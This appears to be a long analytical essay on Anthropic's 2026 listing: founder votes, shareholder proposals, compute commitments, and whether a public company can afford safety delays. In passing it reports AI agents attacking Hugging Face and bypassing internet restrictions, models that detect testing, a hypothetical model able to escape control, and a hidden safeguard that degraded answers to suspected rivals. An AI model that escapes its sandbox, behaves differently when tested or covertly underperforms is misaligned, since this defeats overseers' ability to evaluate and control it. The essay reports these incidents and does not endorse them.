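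Kreps thinks the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic and OpenAI have made their models much more careful about dangerous questions, and she wonders whether they will reconsider if customers can get unrestricted answers from free Chinese models. The PBC law would let Anthropic's directors keep the restrictions even if that meant losing customers. It would also protect them if they relaxed the restrictions after looking carefully at the competition.

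## Pressure from public shareholders who cannot outvote the founders

Public investors cannot vote out Anthropic's directors for keeping a restriction that drives customers away, but they can vote for proposals that management dislikes, and they can sell their shares. Founder control makes those votes largely ineffective. It protects the directors less against a falling share price, because a listed company uses its shares to pay staff, raise money and buy other businesses.

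### Who can put a proposal to a vote

A shareholder proposal is a short resolution that an investor asks a company to put to its annual meeting. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, the company must include it in its voting documents if the investor has held $25,000 of voting stock for a year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Most proposals are requests, typically for a report, and the board can ignore one even if a majority supports it. At Anthropic's offer price, $25,000 bought about 300 shares. Investors who bought in the IPO will not have held their shares for a year until November 2027, so their first proposals will probably come up at the 2028 meeting.

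A company can exclude a shareholder proposal about its ordinary business, which usually includes product decisions, unless the proposal raises a significant policy issue without trying to manage the details. A request that Anthropic report on catastrophic risks would therefore have a better chance of being included than an instruction to hold back a particular model. SEC staff used to give an opinion when a company and a shareholder disagreed about exclusion. In November 2025 they announced that they would stop for most proposals until the end of September 2026, which left investors to sue if a company excluded theirs. Whether the staff have resumed needs checking.

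Texas lets a company set much stricter requirements. Investors in SpaceX need $1 million of stock or 3% of the company to force a vote, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. The Texas statute also requires them to hold the shares for six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Musk has more than four-fifths of the votes, so nobody can meet the 67% requirement without asking for his support.

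Large investors objected before SpaceX's listing. On 9 June, two days before the company priced its shares, the Council of Institutional Investors wrote to SpaceX that a single class of voting stock keeps a board accountable to all shareholders (CII, 2026).

Fund managers cast most of the votes that founders do not hold. Many take advice from a proxy adviser, a firm that recommends how to vote at thousands of annual meetings. Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis dominate the business. Glass Lewis has said that in 2027 it will stop issuing the same standard recommendation to all clients.

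The biggest asset managers run index funds, which hold every company in a market index and so cannot sell one whose policies they dislike. In theory, this gives them an unusual reason to care about AI safety, because damage that one developer does to other businesses reduces the value of the rest of their portfolio. But they seldom back shareholder proposals on such issues. Vanguard supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies in its 2024 voting year. Under SEC guidance issued in February 2025, large holders that press management to change course may also face heavier disclosure rules.

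### What a large minority vote achieves

A proposal that SpaceX's controller opposes would receive less than 18% of the vote even if every other shareholder supported it. At Anthropic the limit is about 43%, because the co-founders also vote their ordinary shares.

At Tesla, where Musk had no majority, a proposal from Newground Social Investment, a small wealth manager in Seattle, won 49% of the vote in November 2025. Musk held about 15% of the votes, so if he voted against it and everyone took part, about 58% of the other votes were in favour. A result like that normally worries directors, because proxy advisers may recommend voting against those who ignore it. Corporate governance experts told Reuters that Musk was structuring SpaceX to avoid the kind of shareholder criticism he had faced at Tesla, so the pressure there did affect the terms of his next listing.

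The best-known AI proposals at founder-controlled companies came to a vote in 2024, when the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk that their generative AI would spread misinformation. The proposals won about 18% of the vote at Alphabet and 17% at Meta. Alphabet's founders hold about 51% of the votes and Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% of Meta's, so more than a third of the outside votes at Alphabet and more than two-fifths at Meta must have supported the request. In the same year, a proposal for a report on AI at Apple, which has no controlling shareholder, won 37.5%. Outside investors were about equally concerned at all three companies, but the founders' votes made the results at Alphabet and Meta look like heavy defeats. Results for later years are in the companies' Form 8-K filings.

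Meta also spent years resisting shareholder proposals about children's safety. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue, The Straits Times reported. Zuckerberg owns roughly 13% of Meta, so he would bear about $2.3 billion of the maximum payment and the other shareholders nearly $16 billion. Shareholders had warned the directors about this risk early and in writing, though their proposals didn't bring about the settlement and the reports they requested might not have prevented the harm.

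A shareholder proposal on AI safety can matter later in court even if it has no chance of passing. If it wins wide support from outside shareholders, directors facing a *Caremark* claim will find it harder to say that nobody warned them.

### How a share price reaches the founders

Public shareholders can put pressure on Anthropic most directly through its employees, whose stock awards lose value when the share price falls. Staff hold options and unearned stock units over about 2.8 billion shares, on top of the shares they already own, so a $10 fall in the price takes roughly $28 billion off the value of these awards. Long-serving employees would probably still have large gains, since existing holders paid an average of $11.49 a share, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on the German website aktiencheck.de. Recent recruits have less protection. Anthropic also has to give new recruits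 more stock when the price is low. An award worth $1 million takes about 9,400 shares at $106 and 13,500 at $74, prices the stock reached within three trading days of each other.

A lower share price also means issuing more shares to raise capital or buy companies. To raise another $50 billion, Anthropic would have to issue 470 million shares at the higher price and 677 million at the lower one. A $10 billion acquisition paid for in stock would take 94 million or 135 million. A low price would therefore reduce the founders' ownership, but they would keep control because their Class F share holds 50.1% of the general vote however many shares are issued.

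Lenders put more direct pressure on revenue. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom, its chip supplier, to cover lease payments. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* relays Fortune's account of the terms. The notes pay 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. If Anthropic had issued the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add $1.7 billion a year in interest, and converting all the notes would give Broadcom shares worth $49.4 billion.

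Bond investors will soon have influence as well. Banks have arranged $63 billion in financing for Broadcom equipment that Anthropic will lease, and they plan to sell the debt on the bond markets in 2027, according to The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO’s Big Winner*. Buyers will want to know whether Anthropic can make its lease payments. Because they do not share in Anthropic's gains, they may be more cautious than shareholders about its growth plans. But they have no financial reason to welcome a safety delay that reduces revenue.

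Stock analysts publish forecasts and price targets, and a company's shares usually fall when it misses the forecasts. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reported an average target of about $116 across five early "buy" ratings and said that some investors were worried about slowing quarterly growth. The Tech Portal gave a range from a $92 fair value at Morningstar to a two-year target of $155 at Melius Research. An investor who pays $106 because of a $150 target is counting on much higher future revenue, and the next quarterly report will be the first evidence of whether it is coming.

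When a company joins a stock index, funds that track the index have to buy its shares, which supports the price and brings in holders who won't sell over a bad quarter. Anthropic will join the Russell 1000 after trading closes on 11 December and could enter the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). Index funds will therefore make Anthropic slightly less exposed to impatient investors, and also less exposed to investors who would sell over safety concerns.

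### Anthropic's bill for computing power

Meeting its spending commitments is far more pressing for Anthropic than pleasing analysts. Its filing of 2 November listed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due by the end of September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

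Some of these contracts are much firmer than others. The table lists the largest amounts reported in Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The terms for Broadcom come from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which describes an earlier draft of the prospectus.

| Supplier | Commitment | Can Anthropic get out? |
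|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161 billion | Only if Broadcom defaults |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice from March 2027 |
| Amazon | $110 billion to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion from November 2026 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |

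Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their computers. However, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that the money falls due only as the companies deliver the capacity. About $214 billion of the $895.4 billion total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. But the total excludes $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

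Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, enough to pay the first year's commitments almost twice over without any revenue or an IPO. The IPO and the private placement then raised $117.6 billion before fees, bringing the total to $249.4 billion.

The bills grow quickly after the first year. Anthropic expects them to total $380.9 billion between October 2027 and the end of 2030, an average of $117 billion a year. If it had to pay them entirely from savings, in evenly spread payments, the money it had before the listing would run out in about April 2028. The money from the IPO, the largest in history, would last it roughly another year, until about April 2029.

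Anthropic's third-quarter sales of $16.96 billion amount to about $68 billion a year, which must also cover salaries and other expenses besides computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five largest computing deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. Customers have not committed to spending a matching amount. Five of them accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects Anthropic to make a profit within a quarter or two and then return to losses.

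A company under pressure can normally save money by doing less research. Under these contracts, Anthropic would still owe its cloud suppliers for computers it left idle, so it would gain more by moving computers from research to paying customers. At least two-thirds of its computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, and demand from customers exceeded supply. Safety research and the training of more powerful models both use this pool of computers, and the company might be more reluctant to interrupt the training.

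### Contracts or shareholders?

Most of this pressure would exist even if Anthropic had stayed private. The payment periods for Google and Amazon began in April and May 2026. By 30 June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). OpenAI, which has no public shareholders, also needs a great deal of money.

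The IPO even relieved some of the pressure on Anthropic, because the company never has to repay the people who bought its shares and they cannot dismiss its directors. Anthropic told investors that the proceeds could give it more freedom in choosing equipment and sources of funding. It owes Broadcom 13% interest when revenue falls short of expectations, so it has good reason to prefer money without such conditions.

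But Anthropic may have signed some of these contracts because it expected to list. Its minimum payments to the three cloud companies rose by about $24 billion between the draft that Reuters saw in September and the filing of 2 November. The $63 billion Broadcom financing became public on the day of the first public filing. Suppliers may have been more willing to deal with a company about to raise $100 billion. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much smaller the commitments would have been without the planned listing.

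The listing clearly adds a public share price that reacts within minutes to news about whether Anthropic can pay for its contracts. Investors in a private company may reprice it on the same news, but months later, at the next funding round. If the shares fell sharply, Anthropic would find it harder and more expensive to raise the money its contracts require after 2028.

### Does going public make companies short-sighted?

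In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein studied innovative American companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003 and then either completed it or withdrew. He found that going public led to about 40% fewer citations for a company's later patents, a measure of their importance, but did not change the number of patents. Skilled inventors left, those who stayed produced less important work, and the companies bought more technology from outside. Because companies choose whether to list, Bernstein could not isolate the effect of listing by simply comparing listed and private ones. He instead used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing. A fall made a company more likely to withdraw but had little to do with the quality of its research.

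The departures are a plausible risk at Anthropic, whose researchers can now sell their shares. However, patents are a poor measure of progress in AI, and most of the companies Bernstein studied were much smaller. He also found a smaller decline where the chief executive chaired the board, which suggests that managers who are hard to dismiss worry less about the market. Musk holds both posts at SpaceX. Daniela Amodei chairs Anthropic's board, and her brother, the chief executive, sits on it. On this evidence, founder control should weaken the effect at both companies but not remove it, because employees can leave no matter who holds the votes.

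In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared listed and private American firms of similar size in the same industries. The listed firms invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which is consistent with managers trying to protect the price. The private firms were mostly small and closely held, so their owners answered to few other people and could take a long view. A founder-controlled listed company falls between the two groups because impatient shareholders cannot remove its founders, but the founders may still need those shareholders' money.

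John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Of these, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's value. The questions were hypothetical, and founders with secure jobs have less to fear from a missed target. However, the executives' most common reason for meeting targets was to build credibility with the capital markets, and Anthropic needs that credibility more than most companies do.

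Other research has found that listed companies invest more than comparable private ones, especially in research and development. *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (2021), by Naomi Feldman and colleagues, reached this result using American tax returns, which cover private companies far better than most data. It also found that companies shifted their investment towards research after an IPO and away from it when they went private again. In *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017), Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu found that listed companies produced more and better patents than private ones in industries that rely on outside money, but had no clear advantage in other industries. Frontier AI relies on outside money more than almost any other business. Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at Chicago, argues that if critics had been right about short-termism over the decades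 they have complained of it, American companies' profits would have suffered, but they did not.

The studies are mostly about whether a listing makes companies invest too little, whereas critics of frontier developers usually worry that they invest too much, too fast, in more capable models. If public investors did make Anthropic cut research, the effect on safety would depend on which research it cut. If Acharya and Xu's result applies, the listing will speed the company up. Either outcome could happen without short-sighted shareholders, and founder control protects against the speed-up only if the founders want to slow down.

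### The first months of trading

SpaceX and Anthropic both released insiders' shares from lock-up in stages, to avoid heavy selling on a single day. At SpaceX, one release of 10% depended on the stock trading at $175.50 or more, at least 30% above its offer price, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). Five releases of 7% followed between 70 and 135 days after the listing, and 28% more after an earnings report. Musk has to wait 366 days to sell any shares, as Fortune (2026) reported, and can then sell them all at once.

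Anthropic's schedule, mostly from *Anthropic Aktie*, starts earlier for ordinary employees. The figures are maximums.

| Date | Shares released | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | $26 billion |
| 15 December | 303 million | $25 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | $25 billion |
| 19 January | 353 million | $29 billion |
| 2 February | 353 million | $29 billion |
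| Two trading days after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | $141 billion |
| After the first-quarter results, or 17 May at the latest | 3.0 billion | $249 billion |

The two largest releases of insiders' shares come just after the company publishes results. This protects buyers, who see the latest revenue figures before those shares can reach the market. It also gives thousands of employees a personal interest in those quarters' results, which affect the price at which they can sell. The company warns in its prospectus that even the expectation of such sales could depress the price and make it harder to raise capital, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*.

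Both stocks rose quickly and then fell below their offer prices. SpaceX fell from its June peak to $127 over about five months. Anthropic closed below $83 on its fourth day of trading and fell to $73.85 on the fifth. Investors feared insider selling, but Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* also describes a wider slump in AI shares. It quotes a strategist who counted eight of the year's ten largest American listings below their offer price the day before Anthropic started trading. The Nasdaq fell by roughly 5% on Anthropic's second day, when the company lost about $109 billion of market value, according to *Anthropic Aktienanalyse* (2026). Neither decline looks like a reaction to the company's governance or safety policy.

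Anthropic's shareholders have so far had a chance to judge only one safety decision. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The shares rose about 7% at the open (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). They closed up 15.9% at $106.45 (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), which added more than $190 billion to the company's value.

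The stock's rise after Amodei's essay is not good evidence that investors rewarded caution. AI shares were recovering generally, and *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) cites Motley Fool's view that the essay did not drive the price. Funds tracking MSCI's global indexes also had to buy the stock by that day's close. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month among the risk factors in its October filing, so attentive investors knew about it before the first trade. The stock had risen about 11% on the previous trading day, before the essay appeared.

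The rise is evidence against the simplest fear, that any delay would immediately lower the share price. Perhaps investors thought six weeks too short to matter, or were relieved that the delay might head off stricter regulation. In either case, the rise is little evidence of how they would respond to a delay that lost Anthropic a quarter's growth.

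## A test case: delaying a profitable model for safety reasons

Anthropic's six-week delay in November was an easy test, because the company had already told investors about it. A harder test would arise if a developer finished training a new model and tests suggested that the model might escape the company's control. Suppose that investigating and fixing the problem would take six months and cost $20 billion in revenue, nearly three-fifths of what Anthropic would take in over six months at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

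Whether waiting is worth $20 billion depends on whose losses count. This example assumes that the delay would remove the danger completely, and that an escape would wipe out a company worth $1.5 trillion and do $10 trillion of damage in total. Shareholders then gain from waiting if the chance of an escape is above 1.3% ($20 billion divided by $1.5 trillion). If everyone's losses count, the threshold falls to 0.2% ($20 billion divided by $10 trillion), or somewhat more if customers suffer from not having the model. Between those two figures, a board acting for shareholders would release the model even though a board acting for the public would delay it.

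No developer can measure such a risk precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below 1.3%. Anthropic told investors that models may detect when they are being tested, which puts "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to a Reuters report carried by Daily Maverick. The decision to delay a model therefore depends heavily on who interprets the test results and what they want to find.

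### If the chief executive wants to wait

| | SpaceX | Anthropic | OpenAI now | OpenAI if listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Musk | Dario Amodei, under a board whose majority the trust elects | Altman, under a board that the Foundation appoints | The same, unless the listing charter changes it |
| Who can overrule the delay | Nobody | A majority of the board | A majority of the board, which may consider only the mission | The same |
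| What investors must learn | Any material effect on results, by the next periodic report | The same | What their contracts entitle them to | The same as at SpaceX and Anthropic |
| Who can sue over the decision | Holders of 3% of the shares | Holders of $2 million in shares | Holders of 2%, worth $17 billion at the March valuation | Holders of $2 million in shares |
| How large $20 billion is | Close to six months of computing fees from Anthropic | 8% of its cash after the IPO | The most it hopes to raise in its current round | Depends on the IPO's proceeds |

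Musk could order the delay himself, and no shareholder vote could reverse it. The $20 billion loss is only an assumption for SpaceX, whose AI business may be too small to lose that much. Anthropic, a rival, will also pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Over six months, those payments would total $18.6 billion and cover most of the loss.

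Anthropic would have to keep paying the same $18.6 billion through any delay, although it can give notice from March 2027. It could still afford to wait, because even if it had to pay for everything from savings, losing $20 billion would make the money run out only about two months sooner. The conditions in its contracts are more dangerous than the lost revenue. Missing revenue targets could raise the interest on its Broadcom notes and put some of Google's funding at risk. Mills reports that failing to meet certain obligations could also trigger defaults under other agreements and force Anthropic to repay debts early. Its bonds are already rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to Mowshowitz.

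OpenAI would have the hardest time raising the money. Private investors have so far been reluctant to provide even $20 billion, and they could ask for better terms once they knew about the delay. If OpenAI were listed, it could sell shares more quickly, but at a price that already reflected the delay.

No securities rule would make any of the three announce the test results themselves. But SEC rules require a listed company to discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its revenue, and Nasdaq's rule on prompt disclosure might require an earlier announcement. If Anthropic told investors only that the model needed more engineering work, they could later call that a half-truth. Employees who knew the real reason could not sell shares in the meantime. This would be awkward early in 2027, when up to 1.7 billion shares held by insiders come out of lock-up just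 after the annual results, because Anthropic would have to disclose the delay first or stop the staff who knew about it from selling.

California's frontier AI law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state might therefore learn of the problem before investors did, but in confidence.

A hedge fund could sue Anthropic for giving up too much profit, but it would probably lose if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest.

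### If the chief executive wants to release

Now suppose the chief executive thinks the tests are too pessimistic and wants to release the model. At SpaceX, the independent directors could object, but Musk could remove them. His 82% of the votes protects a decision to release as fully as a decision to wait. The same is true of the founders' 50.1% at Anthropic, which lets them outvote a pension fund that wants more caution as well as a hedge fund that wants more growth.

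Anthropic differs because directors chosen by the trust could refuse to release the model, or dismiss Amodei if he insisted. The founders might respond by dissolving the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that all seven co-founders, together with a majority of the voting shareholders, can do this. If this means a majority in the general vote, the founders' Class F share is enough on its own. Roberto Tallarita told NPR that the founders and employees could ally against the trustees over this kind of decision, which suggests that employees' votes may count too. The charter should settle which version is right. If the founders must be unanimous, a single co-founder who shared the trustees' worries could block the dissolution.

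The directors chosen by the trustees could also dismiss a chief executive for being too cautious, and the duty to balance profit and public benefit would not prevent this. The trust restrains a reckless founder only if the trustees choose directors who are more cautious than the founder.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the only one of these bodies whose formal power can only favour caution, because it can halt a release but cannot order one. Its members would still depend on the company to tell them about the tests.

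The government might stop a release even if nobody inside the company can. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, published in the newsletter itbb, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. The government could do the same to SpaceX, whether or not it is listed. But the order came three days after Fable 5's release, which would be too late if the danger was that the model would escape before then.

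### Pauses and delays so far

OpenAI was still a private company when it made the largest known pauses of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September, another agent got past restrictions on internet access. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

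OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did poorly in safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). This case most closely resembles the thought experiment, but OpenAI has not published what the decision cost. By late October Mowshowitz was already waiting for version 6.2, so OpenAI may have lost only a few months' sales.

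Anthropic's record before its listing is similar. In April it restricted Mythos to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities, and in June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards. Stavros Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay Mythos, but that they had felt they were "leading the pack" at the time. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic was still private when it did this, but the SEC was already reviewing its draft prospectus.

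Meta has been listed since 2012, and Mark Zuckerberg said it had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). A listed company can therefore delay a model for safety reasons. But Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's shareholder votes, and he used the example to suggest that the industry did not need to slow down together.

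Alphabet's record on delaying models for safety reasons is mixed. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from general release, partly because it worried about false and offensive answers. Weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google told staff it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted, as Nico Grant reported in the New York Times in January 2023. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, the next month. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Investors may have sold because they thought Google had rushed or because they feared it was falling behind.

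A year later, Google switched off the Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people after it produced historically absurd pictures. Alphabet's shares fell more than 4% two trading days later, and Google did not begin restoring the feature until late August. A listed company had withheld a feature for six months, but the feature was embarrassing and earned little money. The Bard episode is the more relevant warning, because a competitor's launch led Google to change its policy even though Google's founders could outvote all other shareholders.

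These cases are too few and too different to isolate the effect of a listing. OpenAI's pauses followed break-ins by its own agents, which might have forced a listed company to pause too. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their income from advertising, so delaying a model costs them a smaller share of it. Their founders also control them, so it is hard to separate the effect of being listed from that of founder control. The comparison includes only delays that companies chose to reveal, and it misses models that were released when they should have been delayed.

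Shai Bernstein's study of going public drew on many companies, but there are only a few frontier developers. Comparing how Anthropic handles its next worrying model with how it handled Mythos would remove some of the differences between companies, but it would not account for the change in Anthropic's competitive position.

### Anthropic's promises on pacing

Amodei's September essay called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that "building it too fast is reckless", but also that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In the passages that NPR quotes, he wrote that Anthropic was seeking a "middle way" by showing that a careful company could succeed commercially.

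Ten days later Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, the company said at the launch that its call for a slower pace concerned models that can fully automate AI research. It expected to be able to train such models soon and thought its current safety measures were inadequate for them. This explanation removes the contradiction but leaves Anthropic to decide when a model can fully automate AI research.

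Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier, Reuters reported. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as treating pacing as something for the industry to do together, and using AI to build better AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Anthropic thus described a commercial reason to accept a danger that it also disclosed. It warned that AI-assisted research could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

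The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* points to another argument in the filing, that making AI safer requires making it more powerful. If that is right, a long delay would harm safety as well as profits.

On 19 November, the first day of trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times quotes him as adding that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports that he told CNBC the same day that Anthropic had been driving at 60 miles an hour and could now drive at 200, but might choose 90. In his analogy, pacing means going 50% faster than before. METR found in November that Anthropic's AI was improving at about twice its previous rate, which would be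 120 miles an hour on the same scale.

The essay and the prospectus are compatible, since both make a slower pace depend largely on what competitors do. The listing-day pledge has no such condition. If Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, it can keep all these promises by waiting. They conflict if tests suggest that Anthropic's model might escape and a competitor that is ahead refuses to slow down. The pledge then requires Anthropic to wait, but the company's scaling policy, which sets out when it will restrict its models, apparently does not. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the February 2026 version makes a pause depend on both a material risk of catastrophe and Anthropic leading the frontier. The policy's exact wording needs checking.

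Shareholders could not easily enforce the pledge in court. It is not in the charter, and a new chief executive could ignore it. Amodei made it after the registration statement took effect, so Section 11 probably doesn't cover it. To prove fraud, investors would have to show that he didn't mean it when he said it and that they lost money as a result. If Anthropic released a model too early and its shares rose, they would have no loss to claim. A court might also find "as long as is necessary" too vague, because Amodei didn't say how confident the company must be or who decides.

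Trustees, employees and journalists can still hold him to it in public. They could watch, for example, the share of Anthropic's research computing that goes to safety, which the company put at about 6% in a sample week in July. That share ought to rise, because Amodei promised on listing day to put more of the staff's talent into checking that its models are safe.

### Why a listing might make restraint harder

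The argument depends on four premises, and each has a serious objection.

1. A safety delay lowers the share price. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's September essay, Dagens PS reports. But investors were then reacting to the possibility that every developer would slow down. Anthropic's stock rose when it alone announced a six-week delay, although other news may explain the rise.

2. The people who decide care about the price. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of its equity, or about $44 million each on average, so a 10% fall would cost the average employee more than $4 million. The objection is that someone with $44 million can afford to lose $4 million, and the founders have pledged to give most of their own shares away.

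3. A private company is under less pressure. Anthropic's history is evidence against this. It removed its commitment to pause dangerous training in February 2026, the month in which it raised $30 billion privately at a $380 billion valuation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as itbb recounts.

4. Investors reward only the caution they can see. itbb argues that Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude without limits helped its reputation, while hardly anyone noticed when SaferAI, an independent group, cut its rating of the company's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9 and then 1.7. A developer can answer this by announcing its delays, as Anthropic did in November. But investors still cannot see a delay that the company ought to have made and didn't.

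### Why it might make restraint easier

The argument for a listing also has four premises.

1. The money lets a developer give up revenue. Anthropic raised $117.6 billion from the IPO and the private placement, nearly six times the cost of the delay. The objection is that its suppliers already have a claim on far more than that.

2. The new investors cannot dismiss the directors for waiting. That is true, but it protects directors who hurry just as well. The company will also have to persuade investors to lend or invest more when the IPO money runs out.

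3. Disclosure exposes carelessness. itbb gives a good example from June. Deep in Fable 5's 319-page safety report, researchers found a hidden safeguard that made the model give worse answers to people it suspected of building rival systems. Anthropic made the safeguard visible to users about a day later. However, Anthropic published that report as a private company. Securities law would not have required the passage, and a listed company's lawyers might have advised leaving it out.

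4. Exposure makes the company more careful. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic apologised and told users about the restriction but kept the restriction itself. Public shareholders who discover something worse have no votes that could force a change, so they would need help from customers, employees or a government.

Anthropic looks better able to fund a delay in 2027, when it could pay for six months from cash. Delays will become harder to fund as its computing bills grow and it has to raise money again, probably after 2028, because its share price will then determine how much stock it must sell to raise each dollar. A second or third delay would also be harder to pay for than the first. Anthropic expects to be able to train models soon that automate AI research, so it may face its most difficult safety decision while it can still afford to wait.

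## When the terms can still be changed, and by whom

Whoever decides whether to release Anthropic's next worrying model will do so under rules that the company settled before its shares began trading. In 2026, founders used IPOs to influence such rules more than anyone else did, although an IPO looks like a good opportunity for outsiders because the company needs money and cooperation from many people at once.

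### How Anthropic's founders got their share

The draft that Anthropic sent to the SEC on 1 June gave its founders no special votes, according to Legal 500. Five confidential amendments followed before the public filing on 26 October, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, and one of them added the Class F share. The Information reported on 18 August that the company was preparing to give its founders extra votes and that the plans could still change. By 28 September, Reuters had seen a draft with the 50.1% figure, according to its report in The Straits Times. EDGAR should show which amendment introduced that figure.

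SpaceX listed between Anthropic's first draft and the August report. Its shares rose 19% on their first day despite Musk's much stronger control. That may have encouraged Anthropic's founders to ask for more control, though nothing public confirms it.

The Information gives the simpler reason that the founders owned very little of the company. Dario Amodei had about 2%, one of the smallest stakes of any founder and chief executive to list a company in recent decades. The seven co-founders own about 22% of the voting Class A stock, going by percentages in Financial Express. With ten-vote shares like Musk's, they would have had 74% of the vote at the listing, but only 32% after giving away the 80% of their stock that they have pledged, if the recipients got one vote per share. The Class F share keeps its 50.1% however much they give away.

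The Long-Term Benefit Trust was short of members that summer. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to The Information. That left three trustees, one of whom, Ben Bernanke, had joined only two months earlier. The trustees may have welcomed the founders' share as protection against outside investors, but they were in a weak position to bargain over it.

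There is no public account of who approved the Class F share. Anthropic amended its charter in September, and loops expected a further amendment just before the IPO to give the founders their votes. Delaware law requires the board to propose such a change and holders of a majority of the votes to approve it. A class of shares gets a separate vote if the change harms its own rights, but dilution of its voting power does not count as such harm. The trust may therefore have had no separate vote on the Class F share.

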